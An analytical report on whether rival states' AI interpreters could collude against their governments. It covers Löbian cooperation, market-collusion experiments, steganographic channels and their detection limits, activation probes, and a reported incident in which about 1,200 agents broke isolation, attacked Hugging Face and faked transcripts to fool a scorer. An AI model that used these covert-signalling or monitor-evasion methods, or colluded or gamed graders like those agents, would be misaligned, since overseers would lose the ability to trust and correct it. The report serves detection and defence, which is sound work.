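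Matching text is a fragile basis for a bargain, since a stray comma would end it, and two interpreters from rival states would have nothing like identical code. Löbian cooperation removes that requirement. Each program searches for a mathematical proof that the other will stay silent. If it finds one, it stays silent, and otherwise it exposes. This looks circular, because each seems to be waiting for the other, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb breaks the circle:

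1. Let S be the statement "both programs stay silent".
2. If a proof of S exists and both programs search long enough, each finds that the other will stay silent, so each stays silent and S is true.
3. The programs' own logic can therefore establish that if S is provable, S is true.
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever a logical system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.
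5. So a proof of S exists, both programs find it, and both stay silent.

Against a program that always exposes, the search finds no proof, so the searcher exposes too and nobody can take advantage of it.

*Proof of Collusion* suggests that two AI debaters with different designs and opposed training could secretly agree to cooperate while appearing to argue in earnest. Each could prove to the other that it will keep the bargain, perhaps by using zero-knowledge proofs. The essay also mentions a theorem by Andrew Critch under which such cooperation is still possible when the reasoners have limited resources. Its author describes the essay as a set of ideas not yet thought through.

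Its contributors raise serious objections. Nisan Stiennon points out that an AI could write a trustworthy program, present it to the other AI as its own source code, and then run different code. An AI could also hide a backdoor in itself like those Goldwasser and colleagues describe. The proofs would also have to be about neural networks, which nobody can yet verify in this way. A commenter adds that if people ever learn to verify networks at that scale, they could use the same methods to make AI much safer. The commission could then check the inspected network directly and might not need interpreters.

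That last objection is weaker if the AIs learn to verify networks before people do. The first objection is also weaker in the commission's case than in general. Stiennon suggests that secure hardware and audits of chip factories could prove which program is really running. The verified data centre is supposed to do much the same for the inspected network. If it also did this for the interpreters and let them see the results, it would remove one of the main obstacles to a binding bargain between them.

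This conflicts with the advice that each state should have the other's interpreter check its own. Thorough mutual inspection might expose disloyalty, but it might also give two disloyal AIs the knowledge they need to trust each other. The commission could have separate copies of the interpreters do the inspecting, let them report only to humans, and keep them away from the interpreters that argue the case. It could also withhold proof of which version of each interpreter will appear at the hearing.

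### Collusion in simulated markets

Experiments on collusion between language models mostly use markets, where researchers can measure it as a price.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, set up simulated sellers run by the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. The sellers chose prices round after round without exchanging messages. The researchers told some to maximise long-term profit and others to focus only on the present, then compared the resulting prices with those expected under full competition.

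| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model (32 billion parameters), one smaller (14 billion) | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Much of this fits the theory. Short-sighted sellers have little to lose from a price war, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't tell when to punish it. The rise with three sellers suggests that adding one participant may not help. When the models were unequal, the larger one led, the smaller one followed, and they reached nearly the same prices as an equal pair, though more slowly. That is discouraging for a commission that hopes a gap in ability will stop the interpreters from colluding.

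A seller that colludes in these markets, though, makes money for its owner at the customers' expense, whereas an interpreter that colludes betrays the state it works for. The experiments therefore show that language models can reach and keep a tacit bargain, but not that they would do so against their principals' interests.

It is unclear whether AIs from different developers collude as readily as copies of one model. *Sticky Collusion* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, reports that models from the same family more often settle on the same choice when they can't communicate, which would make copies the greater risk. But *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which had models play both buyers and sellers, found that mixed groups of sellers were not always less prone to collude than groups using a single model. The choice of model also mattered. Sellers run by Claude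 3.7 Sonnet compromised with buyers more often than those run by GPT-4.1.

Telling the AIs not to collude may not be enough. Keppo and colleagues found that these instructions affected GPT-5-mini's behaviour, but *Sticky Collusion* cites another market experiment in which a rule in the prompt was unreliable and an enforced rule worked. It also cites work in which agents colluded less when they had to put down a deposit they would lose if caught. A deposit has the same problem as a reward, since the state must know what the AI would mind losing.

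### Offering AIs a secret alliance

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would collude when free to refuse. They offered each model a secret advantage in a four-player game, either a private channel to one partner or a private set of strategic hints. They told the model that this advantage was unfair to the other players. A model that accepted had to name a partner, and the alliance began only if the partner agreed.

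Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose Claude as their partner for the hints, so only 3% and 5% of their offers, respectively, led to an alliance. One model that reliably refuses can therefore block a two-party plot, which is encouraging if either state can build such a model.

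But the refusals depended on the offer's wording. When it described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Two interpreters could easily describe their own bargain neutrally, for instance as avoiding needless conflict between the states.

The models were willing to ally with models from other companies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, picked GPT-4.1 for 99% of the hint alliances it proposed. But Zeng and Rudzicz's main comparison doesn't show whether the models would have been more willing to ally with copies of themselves. The models were also playing only for their own scores, so they had no government or employer to betray.

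### The 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated

The largest known case of unplanned cooperation between AIs happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret string called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct what happened.

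Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. While looking for ways to cheat, some noticed that a shared store of software packages recorded what other agents were downloading. One began creating folders there with messages as their names, and about 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly, so they looked for a way to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

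Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that thought they had nothing to lose because they had already seen a flag, and pressed them to volunteer. Agents also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. As far as METR could tell, all of them were small tests.

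OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to communicate through a tool that nobody had intended for that purpose. The most direct lesson for the commission is that the verified data centre would need to rule out shared storage of every kind, including logs and caches. The incident also shows that agents can find a common interest, divide up work and make sacrifices for the group without anyone telling them to.

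It is much weaker evidence about interpreters with rival principals. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. They were all taking the same test and shared the goal of finding a way to fool the scorer. Nobody had assigned them opposite sides, and no agent stood to earn 12 by exposing another. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which may explain part of their behaviour. The number of agents doesn't refute Drexler either, since the project could continue however many declined to join.

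The three investigators had six days on site and far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the agents, even though it was one of the two models involved. Its accounts often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific instance of Sol lying but couldn't rule it out.

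Researchers could test the commission's problem more closely by assigning agents from two developers opposite sides of a question with a checkable answer, then giving both a hidden reason to agree on a wrong answer. They could vary the reward for exposing collusion, the number of rounds and whether the agents could inspect each other, to see under which conditions one of them exposed the collusion.

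## Hidden messages and coordination without messages

The verified data centre can stop the two interpreters from exchanging files, but each still has to hear what the other tells the commission. Two disloyal interpreters could therefore use the debate to arrange a false verdict while both governments listened. They might also arrive at the same false verdict without exchanging messages.

### Two prisoners and a warden

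In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other but reads every letter, and he will cut them off if he suspects a plot. So they have to hide the plan in letters that look harmless. This is steganography, which means hiding a message inside text or behaviour that looks innocent. Ordinary encryption wouldn't help, because a page of gibberish would alert the warden even if he couldn't read it.

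The agents in the OpenAI incident used one kind of covert channel, an unexpected place to talk, but investigators who found the place could read the messages. The commission already reads every word of the debate, so the interpreters would have to use another kind, steganography, and hide their messages in the wording of the debate.

In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how well a hidden channel is hidden. It compares the messages people send when they have no secret with the messages they send when they do. If *P*(*m*) is the probability of message *m* in innocent conversation and *Q*(*m*) its probability when messages carry a secret, the measure is

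ε = Σ *P*(*m*) ln [*P*(*m*) / *Q*(*m*)],

summed over all possible messages. The closer the two distributions are, the smaller ε is. At zero they are identical, and nobody can detect the channel by reading. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, uses a standard inequality to turn this into a limit on any monitor that sees only the agents' outward behaviour:

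detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2).

Suppose loyal interpreters put their strongest test first in half of their reports, and colluding ones do so in 55%. Then ε is about 0.005 and √(ε/2) is 0.05, so a monitor that flags 1% of loyal interpreters can catch at most 6% of colluding ones from a single report. If the monitor sees a hundred independent reports, ε adds up to 0.5 and the limit rises to 51%. A channel that is very hard to detect in one dispute may therefore become detectable over many, if the colluders keep using it the same way.

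Colluders usually have to depart further from innocent behaviour to send more hidden information. Ghanem argues that, as a result, no outside monitor does usefully better than chance when the rate of hidden communication is low enough, and that giving agents tools makes detection harder because they have more places to hide a message. Ghanem has not yet run the experiments that would locate this rate.

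According to Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, methods that bring ε down to zero exist for language models, but all of them need something that only the sender and receiver share, such as a key. This requirement makes collusion harder. Two copies of one model might share such a thing from the start, but interpreters that rival states trained separately would need another source, perhaps an earlier dispute or a common ancestor model.

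### How little they need to say

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the interpreters only have to decide whether to clear or condemn the network, one bit is enough. With one bit, A's interpreter could also signal to B's whether it has found the hidden objective and plans to keep quiet about it. Picking one of eight false charges takes three bits.

In Ghanem's commercial example, supplier agents from competing firms bid on a procurement platform, and some of them secretly agree who will win each round. Naming the winner takes only a few bits, every bid looks defensible, and the platform's operator can't inspect the suppliers' models. The commission would be in the same position as the operator, but with far longer messages to search.

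### Reaching the same plan without contact

Two AIs may be able to coordinate without exchanging even one bit. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon, because each picked what the other person was likely to pick. This is tacit coordination, and two interpreters that both keep quiet about a hidden objective could be doing the same.

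*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses "collusion" only for cases that involve some communication, which can be as indirect as watching what another agent did earlier. This report also uses the word for tacit coordination, but the distinction matters for detection because a search for hidden messages can't find agents that coordinate without them.

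Tacit coordination works best when one plan stands out. Two interpreters that each pick one of eight equally plausible false charges at random will match one time in eight, but a hidden three-bit message would let them match every time. Interpreters built from similar models might match more often than chance even without a message. The commission should therefore worry about tacit coordination mainly when both interpreters report finding nothing, and about hidden messages when they agree on something oddly specific.

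### The transcript as a channel

An interpreter can send information without saying anything false or out of place. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater can prove that it is and choose evidence that also points to neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. The verdict is correct, but the judge has also learned something the debater wanted to convey.

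The mathematical version uses an earlier debate protocol, in which A claims that a long computation will probably end in "yes" and B disputes it:

1. At each step, A states the probability that the next digit in the computation's record is a one.
2. A and B together generate a random number, which fixes the digit in line with A's probability.
3. B makes its own estimate and challenges A if the two are too far apart. The judge settles the challenge by sampling that step directly.
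4. If B never challenges, the last digit is the verdict.

Honest estimates come from samples and are always slightly off, so the judge has to tolerate small errors. If A has the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question, it can nudge every estimate slightly up for yes or down for no. If the nudge stays within a certain limit, an honest B has no good grounds for a challenge, and A's chance of winning hardly changes.

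Each nudge reveals almost nothing, but the nudges all point the same way, so what they reveal adds up. The paper proves that the information the transcript reveals about the hidden answer grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the size of the nudge and *T* is the number of rounds, until it reaches a fixed share of the total. Until then, doubling the number of rounds doubles this minimum, and doubling the size of the nudge quadruples it.

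Suppose every honest estimate would be 50% and A says 51% or 49% instead. A reader who counts the 1s in the record could guess the hidden answer correctly 58% of the time after 100 rounds, 74% after 1,000 and 98% after 10,000. But this one-point shift is much larger than the proof allows. Even in the most favourable case the proof covers, the limit is about 0.04 percentage points, and the same reader would need nearly six million rounds to be right 98% of the time.

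The paper's rate of leakage doesn't carry over to a debate in ordinary language, which leaves far more freedom per round than a tiny adjustment to a number. If an interpreter has eight true and equally persuasive points to choose from, its choice could carry up to three bits at once. For the commission, this means that accurate arguments still leave room for signals.

The paper studies what A discloses to the judge, and only part of the result extends to signals between the debaters. B sees everything in the record that the judge sees, so it can learn anything from the record that the judge can. B can also compare A's stated probability in every round with its own estimate, so it could detect the nudge in far fewer rounds than the judge. The limit on A's nudges depends on B's willingness to object. If a disloyal B colludes with A by declining to challenge it, A can nudge much harder unless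 the commission makes its own checks.

However, the result doesn't show that A and B could keep their signal secret, since the judge has the same record and might notice the pattern. It also doesn't show that B would know which hidden question A was answering. They would need some shared understanding for that, and the paper doesn't examine how two debaters might acquire one. The paper also doesn't test any language models.

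### What language models have managed

The usual starting point is 2024 work by Sumeet Motwani and colleagues on secret collusion. As Rose and colleagues recount, Motwani's team formally defined the threat and showed that leading models of the time could hide information in natural-sounding text. The same year, Yohan Mathew and colleagues showed that simple hidden communication can also emerge on its own when training rewards the wrong thing.

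Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) review evaluations from 2025 in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They report that models could reason in simple codes when instructed to, but did worse as the task became more complex, and they describe the models' skills as nascent. Models have improved a great deal since those evaluations, so the results are a poor guide to what an interpreter could do now.

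Training greatly improves a model's ability to hide messages. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) trained language models to hide 32 bits in their answers, enough to pick out one of about four billion messages. Training stopped once more than half of the answers to unfamiliar prompts carried all 32 bits correctly. Across the models, average scores on standard tests of ability fell by 0.8% to 6.4%, so a state that checked only whether its interpreter still worked well might not notice anything. However, these models were deliberately taught the skill, and nobody has shown that interpreters from two separate developers could establish such a channel unaided during a debate.

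### Watching the listener

Anwar and colleagues point out that looking for strange text is an unreliable way to find hidden messages, because a hidden message can look normal and odd wording can be a harmless by-product of training. Cachin's measure doesn't solve the problem, because it requires a known distribution of innocent messages. To collect those from a suspect model, an investigator would first have to know which of its messages are innocent.

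One proposed test for hidden messages measures what a message enables its reader to do. The tester gives the same message to the suspected receiver and to a "sentinel", a trusted AI of similar ability that doesn't know the code. If the message helps the receiver much more than the sentinel, it probably contains something hidden. The steganographic gap is the share of the benefit that only the receiver gets. It is 0 when both benefit equally and 1 when only the receiver benefits.

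In one experiment, a model learned to keep track of coin flips in private code words. Its notes raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. The gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that knew none of the code words and 0.29 for one that knew half of them. The gap also narrowed when sentinels had longer to think, because they worked out some of the code.

The method works only if the investigator can intercept and replay a message, test the reader's response safely, and see the effect soon enough to measure it. A commission could meet the first two conditions inside the data centre, but not the third if the interpreters are making arrangements for a dispute two years away. The investigator also has to guess what the hidden message is for, since the gap can be near zero on one task and large on another.

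Denamganaï's test avoids that guess by measuring how the partner behaves in its own task. It rewords a message without changing its meaning and checks whether the partner acts differently. It repeats this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the partner's model that has the public history but not the partner's private instructions or notes. If the rewording changes only the partner's behavior, the original wording probably carried a code.

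Denamganaï tried this in simulated markets where sellers could exchange messages. A gap of 1 would mean that rewording completely changed what the partner did and had no effect on the outsider. A separate AI monitor read the messages of either one colluding seller or all the sellers and judged whether there was collusion.

| Market | Partner–outsider gap | Flagged from one seller's messages | Flagged from all messages |
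|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated plans | −0.10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and a code | 0.59 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, a code and stated plans | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The gap identified the markets with a code, while the monitor's answers were useless. But the second row shows that the test misses collusion that needs no code. It can't distinguish two sellers who share a bonus and hide nothing in their messages from two honest ones. It also misses codes carried by a message's meaning rather than its wording, as in the bridge example. Denamganaï scripted the speaker, gave the partner the code and assumed that neither expected the test, so real colluders would probably be harder to catch.

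Another approach compares what the AIs say with what they achieve. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents joint tasks, such as arranging hospital transfers, and let two agents in each group talk in secret without telling them to collude. In 11 of the 19 models tested, the pair gained an advantage over the other agents, but an AI judge found clearly more collusion in the messages of only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, 15 models showed an advantage and 15 showed clearly more collusion in their messages.

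The first result is weaker than it looks because any advantage above zero counted, so noise alone would put about half of the models on the list. The two measures were also only weakly related, and some pairs that planned to collude didn't act on the plan. To use this approach, the commission would have to know what honest interpreters would have achieved, which is what it is trying to find out in a real dispute. It could know this in trial runs on networks with planted objectives.

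### Reading the colluders' activations

Activations may contain evidence of collusion even when messages and behaviour look innocent. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which researchers had told some agents to collude, then applied them to a card game in which one agent secretly signalled to another. The agents invented a new code for each of 20 games. For each of four models, the best method separated colluding games from honest ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Claude models that read only the transcripts couldn't separate them without examples. With examples, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 colluding games.

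The probes therefore worked well on unfamiliar codes, but less well when agents had unfamiliar reasons for colluding. Their performance carried over only partly to agents that had started to collude without instructions. In one such setting, only 2 of 229 colluding runs mentioned the coordination in the transcript, so a monitor that relied on the text would have missed nearly all of them. No single way of combining the agents' scores worked best in every setting, and the commission wouldn't know in advance which to use.

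Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a more basic problem with earlier tests, in which every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the instruction and refused. A probe trained using Rose and colleagues' method scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, no better than guessing. They also rebuilt a second published method, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

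They then trained a better probe, whose innocent examples included agents that had refused to collude. It scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing. A probe trained on agents that had all received the same instruction and chosen freely whether to join still scored 0.73 without the instruction, so it seems to have detected something of the decision itself. In full committee discussions, it detected 45% of attempted collusion and flagged 1% of innocent groups. If 10% of interpreter pairs were colluding, an alarm from such a probe would raise the probability that a pair was colluding to about 83%, while the absence of an alarm would lower it only to about 6%.

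A misaligned interpreter's aims would be in its weights, so there would probably be no instruction to find. Mohsin and Rahman tested something close to this by training a goal of colluding into some agents. Their probes scored 0.995, even on messages the agents wrote before any of them had argued publicly for the group's target. This is the most encouraging result for the commission, but the probes may have detected traces of the training itself, and interpreters that develop their own aims might not have such traces.

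### When neither state can look inside the other's interpreter

In each of these experiments, a single investigator controls all the agents and can read both sides' activations, copy either agent, and replay private instructions. The commission has no such investigator. Ghanem notes that organisations can't normally look inside one another's models, and rival states would guard their interpreters more closely than any company does. A can observe only the words, timing and test requests of B's interpreter, and the mathematical limit on detection applies.

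Both interpreters already run in the data centre, so it might help by applying an agreed probe to each and releasing only a score. But training a probe requires examples of that interpreter colluding, and B may not want foreigners to practise making its most capable system collude. The partner–outsider test would also need the interpreter's private instructions, which might include B's bargaining position.

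Those instructions can also make a loyal interpreter hard to distinguish from a conspirator, because it has a confidential brief from its government and a reason to argue for one side. The method that Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt flagged 76% of agents that had a private brief and a private channel but an honest purpose. If it were used on the interpreters, it might wrongly flag nearly every ordinary partisan as a conspirator.

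Each state can at least probe its own interpreter at home, with full access. A plot between two interpreters needs both, so one state's discovery is enough to expose it. If each state independently had a 45% chance of catching its own disloyal interpreter, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time. The chances would be less independent if the states used the same published probes, and a state that caught its interpreter might prefer to fix it quietly.

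### What the defences cost the debate

The commission could have a neutral AI paraphrase every statement before the other interpreter hears it. In Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt's 2023 experiments, as Denamganaï reports, paraphrasing limited the codes they built to about three bits per thousand characters. A 10,000-word transcript has about 60,000 characters, so at that rate it could still carry about 180 bits, far more than the interpreters need. In Mathew and colleagues' experiments, one-bit messages optimised to survive paraphrasing got through more than 90% of the time. Paraphrasing also can't remove information that an interpreter conveys by choosing what to say.

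Paraphrasing makes the debate less precise. Arguments about a network often depend on exact wording, and a paraphrase can blur the difference between "the probe found no objective" and "there is no objective". An interpreter caught in an error could blame the paraphraser. The commission would also need a paraphraser that both states trusted, which brings back the problem of how to verify a checker. The commission could limit the damage by keeping the original statements for itself and giving the opponent only the paraphrase.

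Fixed formats leave less room for hidden signals. The commission could require interpreters to fill in a form with the name of a test, the result and a probability. Ghanem expects strict formats to shrink the channels that tools open, and the same reasoning applies to forms. If the probability can be any whole percentage from 0 to 100, that field alone can carry almost seven bits. Rounding to the nearest ten percent cuts this to about three and a half.

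Rounding can hurt honest debaters, though. In the protocol that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses, the judge may reject an estimate that is wrong by as little as 0.17 percentage points. Rounding to a whole percentage can introduce an error of up to half a point, so an honest debater could lose because it followed the format. Forms also suit familiar evidence better than unexpected evidence, and an interpreter that found a new kind of deception might have no way to report it on the form.

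Fewer rounds give the interpreters fewer opportunities to signal, and where leakage is proportional to the number of rounds, halving the rounds halves the leakage. But debate needs rounds to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check. The example of counting primes below a billion took about thirty rounds, and the sampling protocol of October 2026 might need 190 runs to catch a false claim reliably. A commission that cut the number of rounds or runs to prevent signalling might no longer catch an ordinary lie.

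The paper on honesty in debate proposes a check that leaves the rounds unchanged. B may also challenge A when A's estimates lean the same way over a long stretch, even if each estimate is acceptable by itself. A stretch four times as long exposes a lean half as large. With this check, an honest A with a true case still wins at least 60% of the time, while an A whose lean is large enough to detect wins less than 1%. The check gives the judge more work and catches only this kind of signal. It also relies on B to raise the challenge, so the commission would have to run the check itself if the two interpreters were colluding.

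Some precautions are easy to take. The commission can release statements at fixed times, so that neither interpreter can signal by pausing, and can start each dispute with fresh copies that have no private memory of earlier disputes. It can also collect both interpreters' findings under seal before either has heard the other, so that the findings can't carry a message between them, and then hold the debate. But if each interpreter expects the other to protect the network, both can still report that it is clean.

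## What a judge can infer when the interpreters agree or disagree

At the end of a hearing, the commission has two reports, each finding the network compliant or non-compliant. It has to decide how much the reports should change its starting estimate of 20%, without knowing whether the interpreters are honest investigators, partisans or conspirators.

### A split along national lines

Most hearings will probably end with A's interpreter defending the network and B's accusing it. Assume for now that A's interpreter defends every network A owns, so its report carries no information. B's interpreter reports non-compliance for 90% of non-compliant networks and 50% of compliant ones.

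In 100 disputes, B's interpreter therefore makes 18 correct accusations and 40 false ones, so an accusation should raise the commission's estimate from 20% to only 31%. Evidence that the commission can check would raise it much further.

### Agreement that the network is compliant

B's interpreter clears two of the 20 non-compliant networks and 40 of the 80 compliant ones. If both interpreters clear a network, the judge's estimate that it is non-compliant should fall to about 5%. The entire drop comes from B's interpreter clearing the network despite having an incentive to accuse.

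Suppose the two AIs collude to clear 30% of the non-compliant networks, or six of the 20. B's interpreter misses about 1.4 of the other 14. Joint clearances then cover 7.4 non-compliant networks and 40 compliant ones, so a joint clearance lowers the judge's estimate that a network is non-compliant only to about 16%. Accusations also become weaker evidence, because B's interpreter makes fewer correct ones and just as many false ones. An accusation now raises the estimate to 24% instead of 31%.

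If the two interpreters colluded on 44% of non-compliant networks, they would clear compliant and non-compliant networks equally often, and the commission could infer nothing from their agreement to clear one. If they colluded more often, their agreement should make the commission more worried. The commission can't observe the collusion rate in real disputes, so it can't tell from the agreement alone whether to be reassured.

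### Reports against a state's own interest

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert found that a rational leader relying on imperfect advice should, in some reasonable circumstances, seek out advisers who share the leader's initial leaning. Kydd explains in *Which Side Are You On* (2003) that this is because advice against an adviser's known bias is highly informative. Myers applied the idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998), arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a proposal's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

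Suppose A's interpreter sometimes condemns A's own network, perhaps because the evidence is too clear to deny. It condemns 10% of non-compliant networks and, by mistake, 1% of compliant ones. If it alone condemns the network, the judge should raise the estimated probability of non-compliance from 20% to 71%. If B's interpreter also condemns the network, the estimate rises to 82%.

If the commission needs a probability of 50% to condemn, B's interpreter can't change the verdict on its own, since its reports move the estimate to 31% or 5%. Only A's interpreter can, and its bias matches the commission's initial leaning towards acquittal, as in Calvert's result. With a threshold of 10%, the commission would initially lean towards a halt, and only a clearance from B's interpreter would change its mind.

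People seem to discount predictable advice. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that a left-leaning newspaper's endorsement of a Democrat moved voters less than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper. Choosing whom to listen to seems harder. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources*, let subjects pick one of two sources with opposite biases before guessing a fact. Subjects often picked the less useful one, most commonly because they were looking to confirm what they already believed. Commissioners should therefore hear both interpreters, even if they think they know which one matters.

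Disloyalty weakens these reports more than any others, because a loyal interpreter so rarely condemns its own state's network that disloyalty can be the more likely explanation even when it is rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that A's interpreter secretly serves B and condemns every network it sees. In 100 disputes, disloyal interpreters would then produce five condemnations and loyal ones fewer than three. The estimate after a condemnation by A's interpreter would fall from 71% to 38%, and after a joint condemnation from 82% to 52%.

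Joint clearances have the same weakness, because B's interpreter also reports against its state's interest when it clears A's network. As Kydd points out, Calvert's advisers don't act strategically. They recommend each option with fixed probabilities, so their honesty isn't in question. An AI that knows how much weight the commission gives to a confession, however, has a reason to fake one.

The commission can ask whether A's government knew about the confession beforehand. If the interpreter privately warned A and A agreed to disclose the problem, the confession is unlikely to be a betrayal, although A's leaders may have wanted an excuse to shut the network down. If the confession surprises A, the commission should rely only on evidence it can check.

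Both interpreters may also condemn a network because they share a mistake, or because they are disloyal and colluding to remove a competitor. The strangest case is when A's interpreter condemns the network and B's clears it. If both interpreters were loyal, these two surprising verdicts would leave the estimate at 33%, but disloyalty on one side or both would be a more natural explanation.

### Rivalry and collusion

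The commission wants B's interpreter to be hostile enough to expose a plot but fair enough not to invent one, and these goals conflict. If B rewards its interpreter for every condemnation, the interpreter has less reason to collude with A's but more reason to accuse compliant networks. If the states reward their interpreters for reaching agreement, false accusations should become rarer, but collusion should become easier.

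The table uses invented figures to compare the earlier example with a sharper and a softer rivalry. Under the sharper rivalry, B's interpreter also catches 98%, instead of 90%, of the non-compliant networks on which it doesn't collude.

| Rivalry | Compliant networks accused | Non-compliant networks cleared by collusion | Estimate after an accusation | Estimate after both clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
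| Sharp | 80% | 5% | 23% | 8% |
| Moderate | 50% | 30% | 24% | 16% |
| Soft | 20% | 60% | 31% | 17% |

When the rivalry is sharp, a joint clearance is useful evidence that a network is compliant, but an accusation is almost no evidence that it isn't, and 83 of every 100 hearings produce an accusation. Accusations are stronger evidence when the rivalry is soft, but the two interpreters then jointly clear about 13 of the 20 non-compliant networks.

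Hostility between the governments doesn't automatically make their AIs hostile to each other. A loyal interpreter will probably adopt its government's attitude, so a worsening quarrel makes false accusations more likely. A misaligned interpreter may be unaffected by the quarrel. Two states could therefore have loyal interpreters that accuse indiscriminately and misaligned ones that still collude. To make collusion harder, the states have to change the AIs' own incentives, for instance by rewarding an AI for exposing collusion.

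Isolating the interpreters from each other prevents them from using the debate to arrange a false verdict, but it also prevents A's interpreter from answering B's charge. An honest error or a fabrication in B's report would then go unchallenged. The commission can avoid part of this problem by collecting sealed findings before the debate, which also lets it compare each interpreter's position before and after. If B's interpreter drops a sealed accusation after hearing A's interpreter, either the accusation has been refuted or the two have colluded. The commission can ask for the refutation and test it.

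### Secret test networks

The commission could measure both failures by secretly mixing in networks whose objectives it knows. Suppose it adds 40 non-compliant networks over several years. Interpreters that make only honest mistakes would jointly clear about four of them, at the 10% miss rate used above. A pair that also colludes on 30% of them would clear about 15. That difference is large enough to notice, and the commission could then use the measured rate of joint failure instead of guessing it.

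This works only if the interpreters can't tell which networks are tests. If they recognise 80% of the tests and behave honestly on those, the colluding pair would jointly clear about six of the 40, which is hard to distinguish from four. The tests may be easy to recognise, because the disputed network is a state's most powerful system and nobody will train dozens of similar ones as decoys. The commission could instead plant objectives in copies of A's network, if A allowed it, but planted objectives may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

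False accusations are harder to measure this way. Training an objective into a network makes it non-compliant, but nobody can certify that a powerful network has no hidden objective. If B's interpreter accuses a supposedly clean test network, the accusation may therefore be correct. The commission could use small networks with fully recorded training as its clean examples, though an interpreter might treat those differently. It could also use the earlier trial, in which one network is presented as belonging to different states, to measure bias without knowing whether the network is compliant.

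### Interpreters from third states

Kydd's model of mediation gives a reason for caution about relying on a third state's interpreter, even though that interpreter has no side to favour and could break up a plot between the other two. In the model, a mediator tells one side in a dispute how determined the other is to fight. A mediator that only wants peace does best by always claiming that the opponent will fight, because that persuades the listener to make a concession. The listener knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator is believable only if it is somewhat biased towards the side it is advising.

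Kydd contrasts two cases. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, had an envoy warn Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but the ruler didn't believe it, and Haig sympathised with the British. In 1999 Viktor Chernomyrdin, a Russian envoy, went to Belgrade while Russia was warning Serbia to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that he did so because Russia was known to favour Serbia and had no reason to exaggerate.

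A third state that mainly wants to avoid a crisis would be tempted to clear A's network whatever its interpreter found. B would have more reason to believe one of its own allies if that ally cleared the network, and A would have more reason to believe one of its friends if that friend condemned it. The commission might therefore do better with two third-state interpreters, one from a friend of each side, than with one from a neutral state. Kydd's argument is about claims that nobody can check, so it matters less when the third state brings a test that the commission can rerun.

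Adding an adviser can also make the existing ones less truthful. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned adviser with less information, a biased adviser with more, or both. In some cases the leader should drop the aligned adviser because this keeps the better-informed one truthful.

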